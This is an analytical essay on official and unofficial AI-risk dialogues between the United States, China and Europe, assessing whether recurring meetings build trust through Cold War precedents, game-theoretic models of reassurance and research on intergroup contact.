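# Dialogues on AI between the United States, China and Europe: do recurring meetings build trust, and what does the Cold War suggest?

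## Official and unofficial channels, and what it means to build trust

Officials, former officials, scientists and company staff from the United States, China and Europe meet regularly to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. They talk about AI in nuclear and other weapons, how AI might help terrorists or hackers, and the possibility of losing control of very capable systems. Some of these meetings are talks between governments, but many more are unofficial. *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, by the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, reports that the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial series of meetings between China and the West. Organisers and funders often say that the meetings clear up misunderstandings and build trust, and they cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists and diplomats kept talking through decades of hostility.

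Two meetings in May 2024 show how much official and unofficial dialogues differ. On 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI, which the two presidents had agreed to at a summit the previous November. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led a delegation from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese officials came from five ministries and agencies and from the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. The talks ended without an agreement, and each government published its own summary. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said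 it had objected to American "restrictions and pressure".

At about the same time, a different group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* includes interviews that two of the Americans gave before they left. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other, a former senior official, asked for anonymity. The Americans hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating an accident. Nobody at the meeting could sign anything on behalf of a government, but the American team had met Pentagon officials beforehand to go over its plans and expected to meet them again to report the results.

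### Who attends, who hears about it, who can commit

Diplomats call official talks, such as those in Geneva, "track one" and unofficial talks, such as those in Thailand, "track two". Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined "track two" in 1981 because official diplomacy could be considered the first track. The later term "track 1.5" refers to meetings that mix serving officials with outsiders.

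| | Who attends | Who hears about it afterwards | Who can commit a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track one | Serving officials acting on instructions | Ministries and leaders, through official reporting; the public, through each side's statement | The officials, within their instructions, and the leaders above them |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials, usually in a private capacity, together with outside experts | The officials' own agencies, and anyone the experts choose to brief | Nobody in the room |
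| Track two | Academics, think-tank staff and former officials | Governments, when participants brief them | Nobody in the room |

These definitions follow common usage, as in the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, but actual dialogues don't always fit them neatly. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones doubts that any definition can cover every case. He also regrets that the word "diplomacy" was ever applied to track two, since only people who officially represent their countries are diplomats.

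The sharpest of the three differences is that only official talks can commit governments. In September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would be held by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). George Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls that as Secretary of State he more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative. He later took part in such meetings and came to value them because people can explore an idea "without committing anyone to anything". R. David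 Edelman takes part in a track two series on AI. "We are not the government," he says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), and governments keep "total deniability" about whatever the participants come up with.

### How an unofficial dialogue runs

A dialogue needs conveners, usually a think tank or university centre on each side. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run Edelman's series for seven years. The conveners choose the agenda and the participants. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) estimates that they typically invite 15 to 20 people. They may also exclude some subjects. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warn that a careless session could spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with dangerous uses.

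Dialogues also need funding. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which covers hotel and conference rooms and briefings before and after. The charity has made or advised on several such grants, including $100,000 for the Brookings series and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks in the dialogue to which DefenseScoop's anonymous official belongs. It defends paying for business-class flights and good dinners because they attract senior people. Funders can also end a series. The Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, ran a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons that stalled in 2019, when, according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, the Trump administration withdrew the money. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear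 Dialogues* (2022), the forum's president, David Santoro, writes that Beijing had already begun sending less senior and less able people in 2018, and that much of the funding dried up as a result.

The discussions are off the record, commonly under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Formal sessions can still be stiff. According to Founders Pledge, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, and speak more freely on the side. Santoro remembers "pre-cooked talking points" in the early rounds of the nuclear talks, and little interest on either side in solving problems except at occasional tabletop exercises, in which participants play out an invented crisis. Almost everyone involved in such dialogues therefore puts weight on coffee breaks, dinners and conversations at the bar. *Ahead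 of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that three American researchers who travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways, over meals and in side meetings, some of them with officials.

Both sides tend to have an unspoken agreement that participants will brief their governments afterwards, even when no official was present. The Americans in the Thailand series do some of this by talking to former colleagues "over a beer". Their anonymous member assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect intelligence on the Americans. He did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster.

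Founders Pledge offers a sensible explanation of why confidentiality matters even if everything is reported back to governments. Colleagues and minders can watch a formal session closely, so participants have to be seen to state the official position there. A conversation at the bar is harder to monitor, and each person can decide how much of it to pass on.

### Why the tracks blur

Sources use these labels less consistently than the table suggests. Santoro calls the Pacific Forum series track 1.5, as does the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, which notes that active government and military officials took part. The Express Tribune classes the same series as track two.

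Official and unofficial dialogues are hard to separate mainly because the Chinese organisations involved have ties to the state. The Pacific Forum worked with two Chinese partners. Santoro describes the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies as an affiliate of the People's Liberation Army, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association as an affiliate of the Foreign Ministry. Chinese officers on leave or retired from active duty set up the foundation, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015). The arms control association also co-organises the AI dialogue that Founders Pledge supported. Founders Pledge says Chinese participants inevitably attend with the Party's permission, and it finds the term "track 1.5" of little use because so many track two meetings amount to the same thing.

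American participants are not fully independent of their government either. Many are recent officials, and some will be officials again. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, also sponsored the research behind *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, Santoro and Gromoll's review of the nuclear series.

Participants' closeness to the state can make these meetings more useful but also harder to judge. A Chinese scholar with contacts in the Foreign Ministry can pass an idea on to people who make decisions. But the same scholar may be speaking on instructions. If so, a friendlier tone reflects those instructions and is weak evidence of what the scholar has come to believe.

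### Trust and the things people mistake for it

USIP and NTI both describe unofficial meetings as places where participants build trust, but neither explains what building trust involves. Founders Pledge calls public discussion of the subject "often extremely fuzzy". Much of the confusion comes from using the word "trust" for four separate things.

Trust, in the strict sense, is the belief that the other side will continue to show restraint even when it could gain by abandoning it. Accurate perception means having true beliefs about the other side's intentions, capabilities and reasoning, comforting or not. A dialogue can correct misperceptions without creating trust. In the nuclear talks, for example, Chinese experts refused to say that China was modernising its arsenal to "strengthen deterrence". It eventually emerged that the word "deterrence" suggested blackmail to them, and the two sides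 then spent several rounds on shared definitions. An American who took part in this will understand Chinese statements better, but has no new reason to expect Chinese restraint. Santoro himself hesitates over the word "trust", writing that it took years to build trust "or, rather, 'rules of engagement'" between the experts.

Shared interest is also different from trust. Edelman says that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. Neither government wants a terrorist group to use AI to build a biological weapon, so each can expect the other to try to prevent this, even if they don't think well of each other. That expectation holds as long as their interests coincide, and trust starts to matter only when they diverge.

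Finally, a state can rely on verification, which means acting on what it can check. The Thailand group arrived at this in an exercise where a weapon from one imaginary country hits a plane from another and kills the pilot. The algorithm was at fault and nobody intended the strike. The participants quickly saw that, between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side" that said so, even if it was true. Since neither country would let the other's investigators in, the group turned to standards for how each should investigate its own accidents and keep the faulty weapon out of service until it had fixed the problem. Verification is harder for AI than for missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because a photograph can't show what software can do.

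Better information can also rightly lower trust. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built up what Founders Pledge calls the largest biological weapons programme in history. An American official who took the signature at face value trusted Moscow more than the facts warranted. Seeing the work in one of the programme's laboratories would have lowered that trust.

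In the same episode, Moscow also misjudged Washington. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, recalled that Moscow was convinced defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland was cover for a secret American weapons programme. Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have dispelled this belief and perhaps averted the Soviet build-up. This is speculation and relies on defectors' testimony. Still, full information on both sides should have made Moscow trust Washington more and Washington trust Moscow less. A dialogue that leaves participants more suspicious may therefore still have succeeded. Some defenders of dialogue want only better information about the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials argued for renewed AI talks because of the insight they would give into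 China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### Four outcomes

When someone says that a dialogue "worked", the claim could refer to any of four outcomes, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A meeting took place.
2. Participants changed their minds.
3. A government changed its policy.
4. The other side could rely on the change.

A press release can show that a dialogue took place. It is much harder to show that the dialogue changed what participants think, because the testimony tends to come from someone else. An anonymous American told DefenseScoop that the exercise with the pilot was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", which is an American's impression of what some Chinese colleagues thought. Participants in unofficial dialogues also think differently from the people who would have to negotiate. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of official US–China dialogues, and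 six people active in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic, while the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The poll is weak evidence, because it covered only thirteen people, found through Kimmel's own contacts and referrals. It also cannot show whether taking part in dialogues makes people more hopeful or whether hopeful people are more likely to take part.

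Practitioners use the term "transfer" for the step between the second outcome and the third, when ideas or information pass from the dialogue to policymakers. The same anonymous American believes that AI would probably not have reached the presidents' agenda in November 2023 without track two. That may be right, but it is a participant's judgment of their own work. Santoro gives a less flattering example. After Xi and President Obama met in 2013, several Chinese experts in the nuclear dialogue said they would recommend official nuclear talks to their government, but Beijing kept refusing them. Santoro has more reason than most to claim success, yet says the question of the dialogues' real impact is "most certainly unanswerable".

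A change of policy can still be useless to the other side. The United States and China have a Defense Telephone Link for crises. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American Secretary of Defense tried to reach his counterpart on it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is an outcome of the third kind. It will count as the fourth only if each side can expect the other to answer.

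## How repeated meetings could change what rivals believe

Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wants. Each arms because it fears the other, and each takes the other's arming as proof that its fear was justified. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and most arguments for dialogue between rivals start from it. If false beliefs add to this fear, people who meet often enough might correct those beliefs.

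The American political scientist Robert Jervis begins *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), one of the standard accounts of that dilemma, with Rousseau's story of a group of hunters. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Even a hunter who prefers the stag will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay, and telling them about his doubts makes matters worse because they will then expect him to leave.

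Another problem is that the things states do to protect themselves often threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. The Germans understood this, but the British tended to overlook it.

Jervis traces this kind of misperception to two failures of empathy. Leaders don't see that their own weapons frighten others, so they don't see that others may be arming out of fear. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, Soviet alarm could only be a sign of guilt.

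Too much empathy is also dangerous. Jervis argues that the British mistook Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War. A government that knows about the security dilemma therefore still has to judge how likely it is that its rival is frightened rather than aggressive.

### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned that judgment into a calculation, first in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later in a book. Kydd calls a rival trustworthy if it would rather return restraint than exploit it, and defines trust as the probability that a government assigns to its rival being trustworthy.

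An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two governments must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous AI system or hold back. The table gives one government's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that a trustworthy rival will hold back and an untrustworthy one will race, and let *p* be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60% therefore does better on average by racing, even though it thinks its rival is probably trustworthy.

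A dialogue that reassures only one of the two governments may change nothing. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) considers a case in which everyone knows that one side is trustworthy, but that side strongly distrusts the other. The trustworthy side will race out of fear. The other side can foresee this, so it races too, however peaceful it is.

The probability of rival restraint that a state needs before holding back makes sense can also change. Jervis thought that the harm from being exploited did most to drive the security dilemma, since a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In the example, suppose that inspections would reveal cheating early enough to raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. The required probability then drops from 2/3 to 1/2. This makes restraint easier to justify even if neither side trusts the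 other more. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps for the same reason, because each step risks less.

### What a friendly statement is worth

Suppose the government starts with a 0.5 probability that its rival is trustworthy, then sends a delegation to a meeting where the rival's delegates say their country wants restraint. A trustworthy rival would say this 90% of the time, and an untrustworthy one would say it 80% of the time because it is easy to say and might lull the listener. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.53, so this cheap talk has barely changed the government's estimate.

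Each statement multiplies the odds that the rival is trustworthy by 9/8. Six of them raise the probability to 0.670, just above the 0.667 needed, but only if they are independent, meaning that for either type of rival, hearing one statement doesn't make the next more or less likely. If six delegates repeat the same talking point, only the first adds evidence, and the estimate stays at 0.53. More meetings therefore help only if they produce new evidence.

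The government would learn more if the rival made no friendly statement. Trustworthy rivals fail to make one 10% of the time and untrustworthy rivals 20%, so silence would lower the estimated probability that the rival is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.33.

Real reassurances are hard to score in this way because nobody knows the percentages. Founders Pledge cites a Reuters report that Chinese participants in the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The value of those assurances depends on how likely the participants would have been to say the same thing if China did plan such threats. Founders Pledge adds that trust affects both the starting probability and how far new evidence shifts it. A listener who thinks the speaker is a liar will put the two percentages closer together.

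### Costly signals

Now suppose the rival does something that 90% of trustworthy governments would do but only 30% of untrustworthy ones would, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. That single act raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, well above the bar.

Kydd's theory explains why such acts should exist. Any government that holds back risks being exploited, but an untrustworthy one also wants to exploit the other side and gives up that chance, so it is always less willing to hold back. The difficulty is choosing the right issue to start with. If the stakes are very low, an untrustworthy government will cooperate so that it can cheat later over something bigger. If they are very high, even a trustworthy government won't risk cooperating. Kydd argues that there is always a range in between where only trustworthy governments will cooperate, however deep the initial mistrust.

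Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a version of Kydd's game for money. The experimenters paired players at random. Each player knew their own type, but only the odds that their partner was trustworthy. Each pair played two rounds, and the stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to double those in the second.

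As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had carried medium stakes. But the effect was much weaker than predicted. Even at the best stakes, only a little over 40% of these pairs ended up cooperating. When players knew their partner had a two-in-three chance of being trustworthy, the figure peaked at 54%. When the chance was one in three, cooperation failed 60–80% of the time even at medium stakes, which counts against Kydd's claim that reassurance can start from any level of mistrust.

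Some players were more pessimistic than the evidence warranted. Among trustworthy players in conditions where it made sense to cooperate in the first round, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. The players were students playing for a dollar a round, and Yoder and Haynes allow that officials might reason better. The players also couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether conversation would have closed the gap.

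Conversation might help in ways that the arithmetic leaves out. A sacrifice reassures a rival only if the rival notices it and understands how much was given up, which delegates can explain. They can also work out beforehand which sacrifice the other side would find convincing.

### Misreadings that nobody notices

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work suggests another use for dialogue. They study what happens when one government holds back and the other mistakes this for racing. The second government may then race in response, even if both are trustworthy.

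If A knows that B misread it, A can excuse B's racing and keep holding back until B reads it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two trustworthy sides in this position eventually settle into peace. If A doesn't know, it sees only that B is racing, concludes that B is probably untrustworthy, and races too. B now sees real racing and neither side has a reason to stop, so one mistake at the start can leave them in conflict permanently.

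This is most likely when misreadings are rare, because a hostile-looking act then strongly suggests a hostile rival. The proof assumes simplified players who think only about the current round, but the pattern is recognisable in the dispute over Taiwan. At a conference in Singapore in 2022, the American defence secretary said that Beijing had changed its policy and Washington had not. The Chinese defence minister blamed the change on Taiwanese separatists and "outside forces".

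In such a case, a meeting could be useful even if nobody makes a convincing promise. B's delegates only have to describe what they thought they saw. A can then look at its own conduct and work out whether B made a mistake. An untrustworthy government could still falsely claim a misreading to excuse its own racing, but A can often check whether the claim is plausible.

### Seven mechanisms and how to test them

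The Founders Pledge report on unofficial dialogue describes many ways such talks might reduce danger. These fall roughly into seven mechanisms, most of which don't require trust.

Participants in a dialogue can learn things that nobody means to reveal, such as who speaks first, who defers to whom, and whether the other delegation listens to its own AI safety scientists. During the Cold War, Soviet moderates got even basic figures on the military balance from foreign contacts, including those they met at the Pugwash conferences of scientists. But a dialogue can also spread false information. The engineer Missy Cummings has warned that exaggerated claims about a country's AI could push others to spend heavily on trying to copy something that may not be achievable.

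In problem-solving, outside experts do work that diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge to do. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, worked on a shared understanding of the word "autonomy". Over the years, this work also creates a network of experts who know how the other country makes decisions. They can tell each other when a government might be open to a proposal, and some of them later take government jobs.

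Trial balloons are ideas that officials ask unofficial participants to float. If the other side dislikes the idea, officials can drop it without embarrassment.

Unofficial meetings can also keep contact going when a new president ends official talks, perhaps with the officials who lost their jobs taking part. But they could be worse than forgetting if they preserve old grievances without their explanations. In one version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each generation knows only the rival's latest move. Conflicts then break out repeatedly but also end, because people eventually realise that the fighting could have started by accident.

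According to the Founders Pledge report, the strongest mechanism is drawing attention to neglected risks. Officials are busy with immediate problems, and a dialogue can put a more distant danger in front of several governments at once. Delegates who arrive without research while the other side brings long reports may be embarrassed into starting their own. The approach can backfire if officials come to see the risk as a foreign idea.

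The best story about crisis contacts comes from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker, then at the Pentagon, told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues and that word reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their counterparts to deny that an attack was coming. General Mark Milley reportedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. The account of how the warning reached the Pentagon comes from one anonymous person, and Washington might have heard it some other way.

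Founders Pledge admits that it has only partly validated these mechanisms. Each of them implies something that an investigator could look for.

| Mechanism | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Participants predict the rival's conduct better than similar experts who stayed at home | They grow more confident but no more accurate |
| Problem-solving for diplomats | Drafts show a solution passing from the dialogue into an official text | Officials already had the solution, or never used it |
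| Expert networks | Former participants use their contacts or knowledge in government | Governments ignore them, or appoint people with no such experience |
| Trial balloons | The unofficial reaction matches the later official one | The official reaction regularly contradicts it |
| Continuity across changes of government | New officials pick up work that the dialogue kept going | They start again from nothing, or the dialogue stops when official talks do |
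| Attention to neglected risks | A ministry starts work after a briefing, and its papers refer to it | Ministries with no link to the dialogue start work at the same time |
| Crisis contacts | A warning reaches leaders through participants first, and leaders act on it | Contacts stop replying, or official channels are faster |

Only information exchange is directly relevant to whether a rival will keep showing restraint. The other six could succeed even between governments that expect the worst of each other.

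### Why understanding may not be enough

The strongest sceptics are the "offensive realists", the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer. They hold that a government can almost never be confident of another's intentions and must plan for the worst.

Part of their case is that rivals have reasons to misrepresent themselves. An untrustworthy government gains by seeming trustworthy, which is why it makes the friendly statement 80% of the time. Kydd suggests looking for acts that such a government would be unwilling to take. Yoder and Haynes think this refutes offensive realism as an account of how rational governments must behave, though their experiment suggests that some people do behave as it describes. They also point out that a model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay, which seems to support the pessimists, allows only statements that governments lose nothing by making. That defence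 of reassurance gives little support to a dialogue that produces only talk. Kydd's solution is also harder to apply than to prove, because the right stakes depend on what the rival wants, which the other government doesn't know.

Intentions can also change because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors or even themselves. Suppose a costly signal has raised the estimated probability that a rival is trustworthy to 0.75, but there is a one-in-five chance that a trustworthy rival will come under untrustworthy leaders before the agreement matters. The probability that the rival will be trustworthy when it matters is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, which is low enough that the government should race after all. Regular meetings might give early warning of such a change, as inspections can, but they can't prevent it.

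The hardest objection for supporters of dialogue is that some conflicts involve no misunderstanding. If the rival in the example got 5 for racing alone instead of 3, it would do better by racing whatever the other side did. Even if dialogue gave each government a perfect understanding of the other, it would only show them that racing was the right response. Jervis points out that even rivals like these may cooperate if they expect to deal with each other indefinitely, because cheating now would lose them the benefits of cooperating later. They would be relying on each other's self-interest rather than on trust.

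### Can people read intentions face to face?

Defenders of diplomacy reply that people learn a great deal from being in a room together, not only from the statements they exchange. The political scientist Marcus Holmes argued in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013) that scholars were wrong to dismiss such meetings as cheap talk. Holmes's explanation drew on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when someone performs an action and when they watch another person perform it. That explanation is shaky, because *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition*, a philosophical review of the evidence, gives these cells a fairly minimal role in how people understand each other. People might still read intentions in person by some other means, but the neuroscience doesn't establish that they can.

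Holmes later worked with Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between leaders, on why some meetings go well and others badly. In *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019), they borrow four conditions for a positive bond from the sociologist Randall Collins. The people must meet in person, keep outsiders out, focus on the same thing and share a mood. Holmes and Wheeler think Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev formed such a bond over four summits.

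Holmes and Wheeler also describe the 1961 Vienna meeting between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, which produced understanding without trust. Kennedy said afterwards that each at least knew better where the other stood, but also that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler believe that dominating the meeting encouraged Khrushchev to put nuclear missiles in Cuba the following year. If so, the meeting taught Khrushchev something about Kennedy but also made the world more dangerous.

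Even when two people form a bond, what matters for AI is what their governments will do. A delegate can be sincere and still not know the government's plans, in which case even a perfect reading of that person's face would reveal nothing about those plans. Leaders at a summit control some of the policy they discuss, but participants in unofficial dialogues usually don't. Meeting the same delegate again doesn't necessarily add independent evidence either, since someone who was misinformed or a good liar at the first meeting may well still be so at later ones.

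The theory is also difficult to test after the fact, because anyone who knows that a summit succeeded will easily remember a shared mood. In a better test, observers would rate the four conditions during a series of meetings, before anyone knew the results, and researchers would then compare the ratings with what each government later did.

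## Experiments and statistical studies of contact between rivals

Theories of reassurance explain how meetings could change what rivals believe about each other, but not how often this happens or how long it lasts. Social psychologists have studied contact between hostile groups for about a century, mainly to find out whether it reduces racial and religious prejudice. The charity Founders Pledge reports that many organisers and funders of unofficial dialogues cite this research, though the charity chose not to rely on it.

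Most of the research goes back to *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), in which the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. Allport expected little good from casual contact and warned that without these conditions the result could be "the more contact the more trouble".

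A dialogue on AI can meet most of the conditions. Conveners can invite people of similar rank from each country and give them a problem that both want to solve, such as how to investigate an accident with a military AI system. Official support is harder to secure, because a government may let its experts attend while its leaders describe the other country as an adversary.

Pettigrew and Tropp describe some of the early evidence, from American public housing, in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006). Two housing projects in Newark put Black and white residents in separate buildings, while two in New York assigned apartments without regard to race. Researchers interviewed white housewives in all four. Those in New York thought better of their Black neighbours and were more supportive of mixed housing.

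This fits Allport's theory, but white families who objected to Black neighbours may have been less willing to move into the New York projects. If so, the women there already differed from those in Newark before they met their neighbours. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises when the people or cases that get a treatment already differ from those that don't. It affects almost all the evidence on dialogue between rivals.

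### What a correlation of –.215 means

In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was –.215, and 94% of the samples showed less prejudice among people with more contact.

Correlations run from –1 to 1, and the minus sign here means that more contact goes with less prejudice. Squaring –.215 gives 0.046, so differences in contact account for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice, and many people with a lot of contact are still prejudiced. If contact and prejudice both follow a bell curve, about 57% of the half of a population with more contact would be less prejudiced than the median person, compared with 43% of the half with less contact.

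The number also can't by itself establish that contact caused the difference, since tolerant people may seek out other groups and prejudiced people avoid them. Pettigrew and Tropp tried to address this by rating how much choice participants had and focusing on situations with very little. They concluded that self-selection did not explain the result. They also found larger effects in the more rigorous studies, and cited earlier work suggesting that contact reduces prejudice more than prejudice reduces contact.

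Allport's conditions were helpful but not essential, since contact was associated with less prejudice even in studies not designed to meet them. If that holds for diplomacy, a badly organised dialogue might still do some good.

### What happens when chance decides who meets

Random assignment solves the selection problem because people's existing attitudes then don't affect whether they meet the other group. Few of the 515 studies used it. Paluck, Green and Green report in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (2018) that 5% were experiments, 71% were surveys, and the rest compared people who had had contact with the other group with people who had not, without assigning them at random.

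Paluck, Green and Green found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person in the contact group was less prejudiced than about 65% of the comparison group.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect from a diplomatic programme. Contact did most to reduce prejudice against people with disabilities. For race, ethnicity, religion and immigration, which are closer to national rivalry, the average effect was 0.25.

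Larger studies also found smaller effects. This often happens when researchers publish the small studies that worked and not the ones that failed. When Paluck, Green and Green extended the trend to a hypothetical study of infinite size, the predicted effect was about zero. That estimate is very uncertain (–0.46 to 0.43), so it doesn't prove that contact is useless.

The average effect was also much smaller in the three studies whose researchers set their plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. It was 0.016, compared with 0.451 in the others. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, particularly as they dealt with transgender people in Miami, immigrants in the Norwegian army, and Christians and Muslims in Nigeria. Still, the gap is large enough to make it risky to plan a dialogue as if 0.39 were the true figure.

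The participants were also very different from diplomats. Thirteen of the 27 studies used college students, and no study of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25. One of the studies closest in format to a track two dialogue brought Israeli and Palestinian high-school students together for six monthly discussions and a trip to an amusement park. An experienced participant in a track two dialogue, such as a retired general who has studied the Chinese military for thirty years, has firmer opinions than these students and more evidence for them.

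These experiments also did not measure trust in the sense that matters for arms control. Researchers asked people what they thought of the other group or of related policies, counted their friends and emails across group lines, or tested them for unconscious bias. These measures do not show whether participants became better at judging what the other group would do. A delegate who came home feeling warmer towards a rival that was planning to cheat would count as a success in a contact study, even though the diplomacy would have failed.

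The evidence on Allport's conditions is weaker still. None of the 27 studies deliberately varied them, for instance by giving some groups a shared goal and others none. Paluck, Green and Green therefore think it is too early to choose between Allport, who considered the conditions necessary, and Pettigrew and Tropp, who did not. They mention one recent experiment that supports Allport's warning about casual contact. Researchers sent Spanish speakers to wait at randomly chosen commuter train stations, and prejudice rose among the non-Hispanic passengers who saw but never talked to them.

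### Computer classes in northern Nigeria

One of the best experiments on contact between groups in violent conflict took place in northern Nigeria. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren offered 16 weeks of computer training to low-income Christian and Muslim men. They randomly assigned some men to mixed classes and others to classes of their own religion, while a third group took no class. The researchers asked the men about their attitudes and had them play games in which they could share real money with a partner or destroy some of the partner's money.

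Paluck, Green and Green report that after four months of learning side by side, the men in mixed classes were no less prejudiced. They did discriminate less in the games than men in single-religion classes. But a comparison with men who took no class shows that most of this difference came from more discrimination by the men in single-religion classes, rather than less discrimination in the mixed classes.

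So the benefit of a mixed meeting may depend on what its participants would do without it. If American AI experts would otherwise spend the week discussing the Chinese threat with other Americans, a joint dialogue might keep their views from hardening, even if it didn't make them friendlier. A survey of participants before and after the dialogue would then show no change and miss this benefit.

Evidence that the effects of contact last is weak throughout the literature. The 2018 review included studies that measured effects as little as one day after contact began, and only eight of the randomised studies in Pettigrew and Tropp's collection had waited even that long. In one later experiment, white and Latino students at an American university spent three weekly sessions on exercises meant to make them friends. Over the next ten days, those with a partner from the other group were hardly more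 likely to start conversations with members of that group. Some studies covered longer periods, including a year of sharing a college room, but a dialogue on AI would need to affect how someone interprets an ambiguous event several years later.

### Kelman's workshops

The best-known attempt to use social psychology in an international conflict was a series of problem-solving workshops run by Herbert Kelman, a psychologist at Harvard. During the 1970s and 1980s, he brought influential Israelis and Palestinians together for private discussions. In such workshops, participants explain their needs and fears to each other and then look for solutions that both sides could accept.

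Admirers say the workshops helped prepare for the Oslo Accords of the 1990s. Founders Pledge cites one account in which many participants later became official negotiators and used the relationships they had formed. According to Kelman, such meetings can help official talks by training people who may later negotiate, supplying ideas for an agreement, and creating a political climate in which negotiation is possible.

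The careers of Kelman's participants are limited evidence for the first of these. Kelman invited influential people, and governments choose negotiators from among influential people, so some participants would probably have become negotiators anyway. To measure what the workshops added, researchers would need to compare participants with similar Israelis and Palestinians who were not invited, and ask both groups their views of the other side before the workshops, soon afterwards and again years later. A participant's later job doesn't show whether those views changed, because someone may negotiate without having changed their mind.

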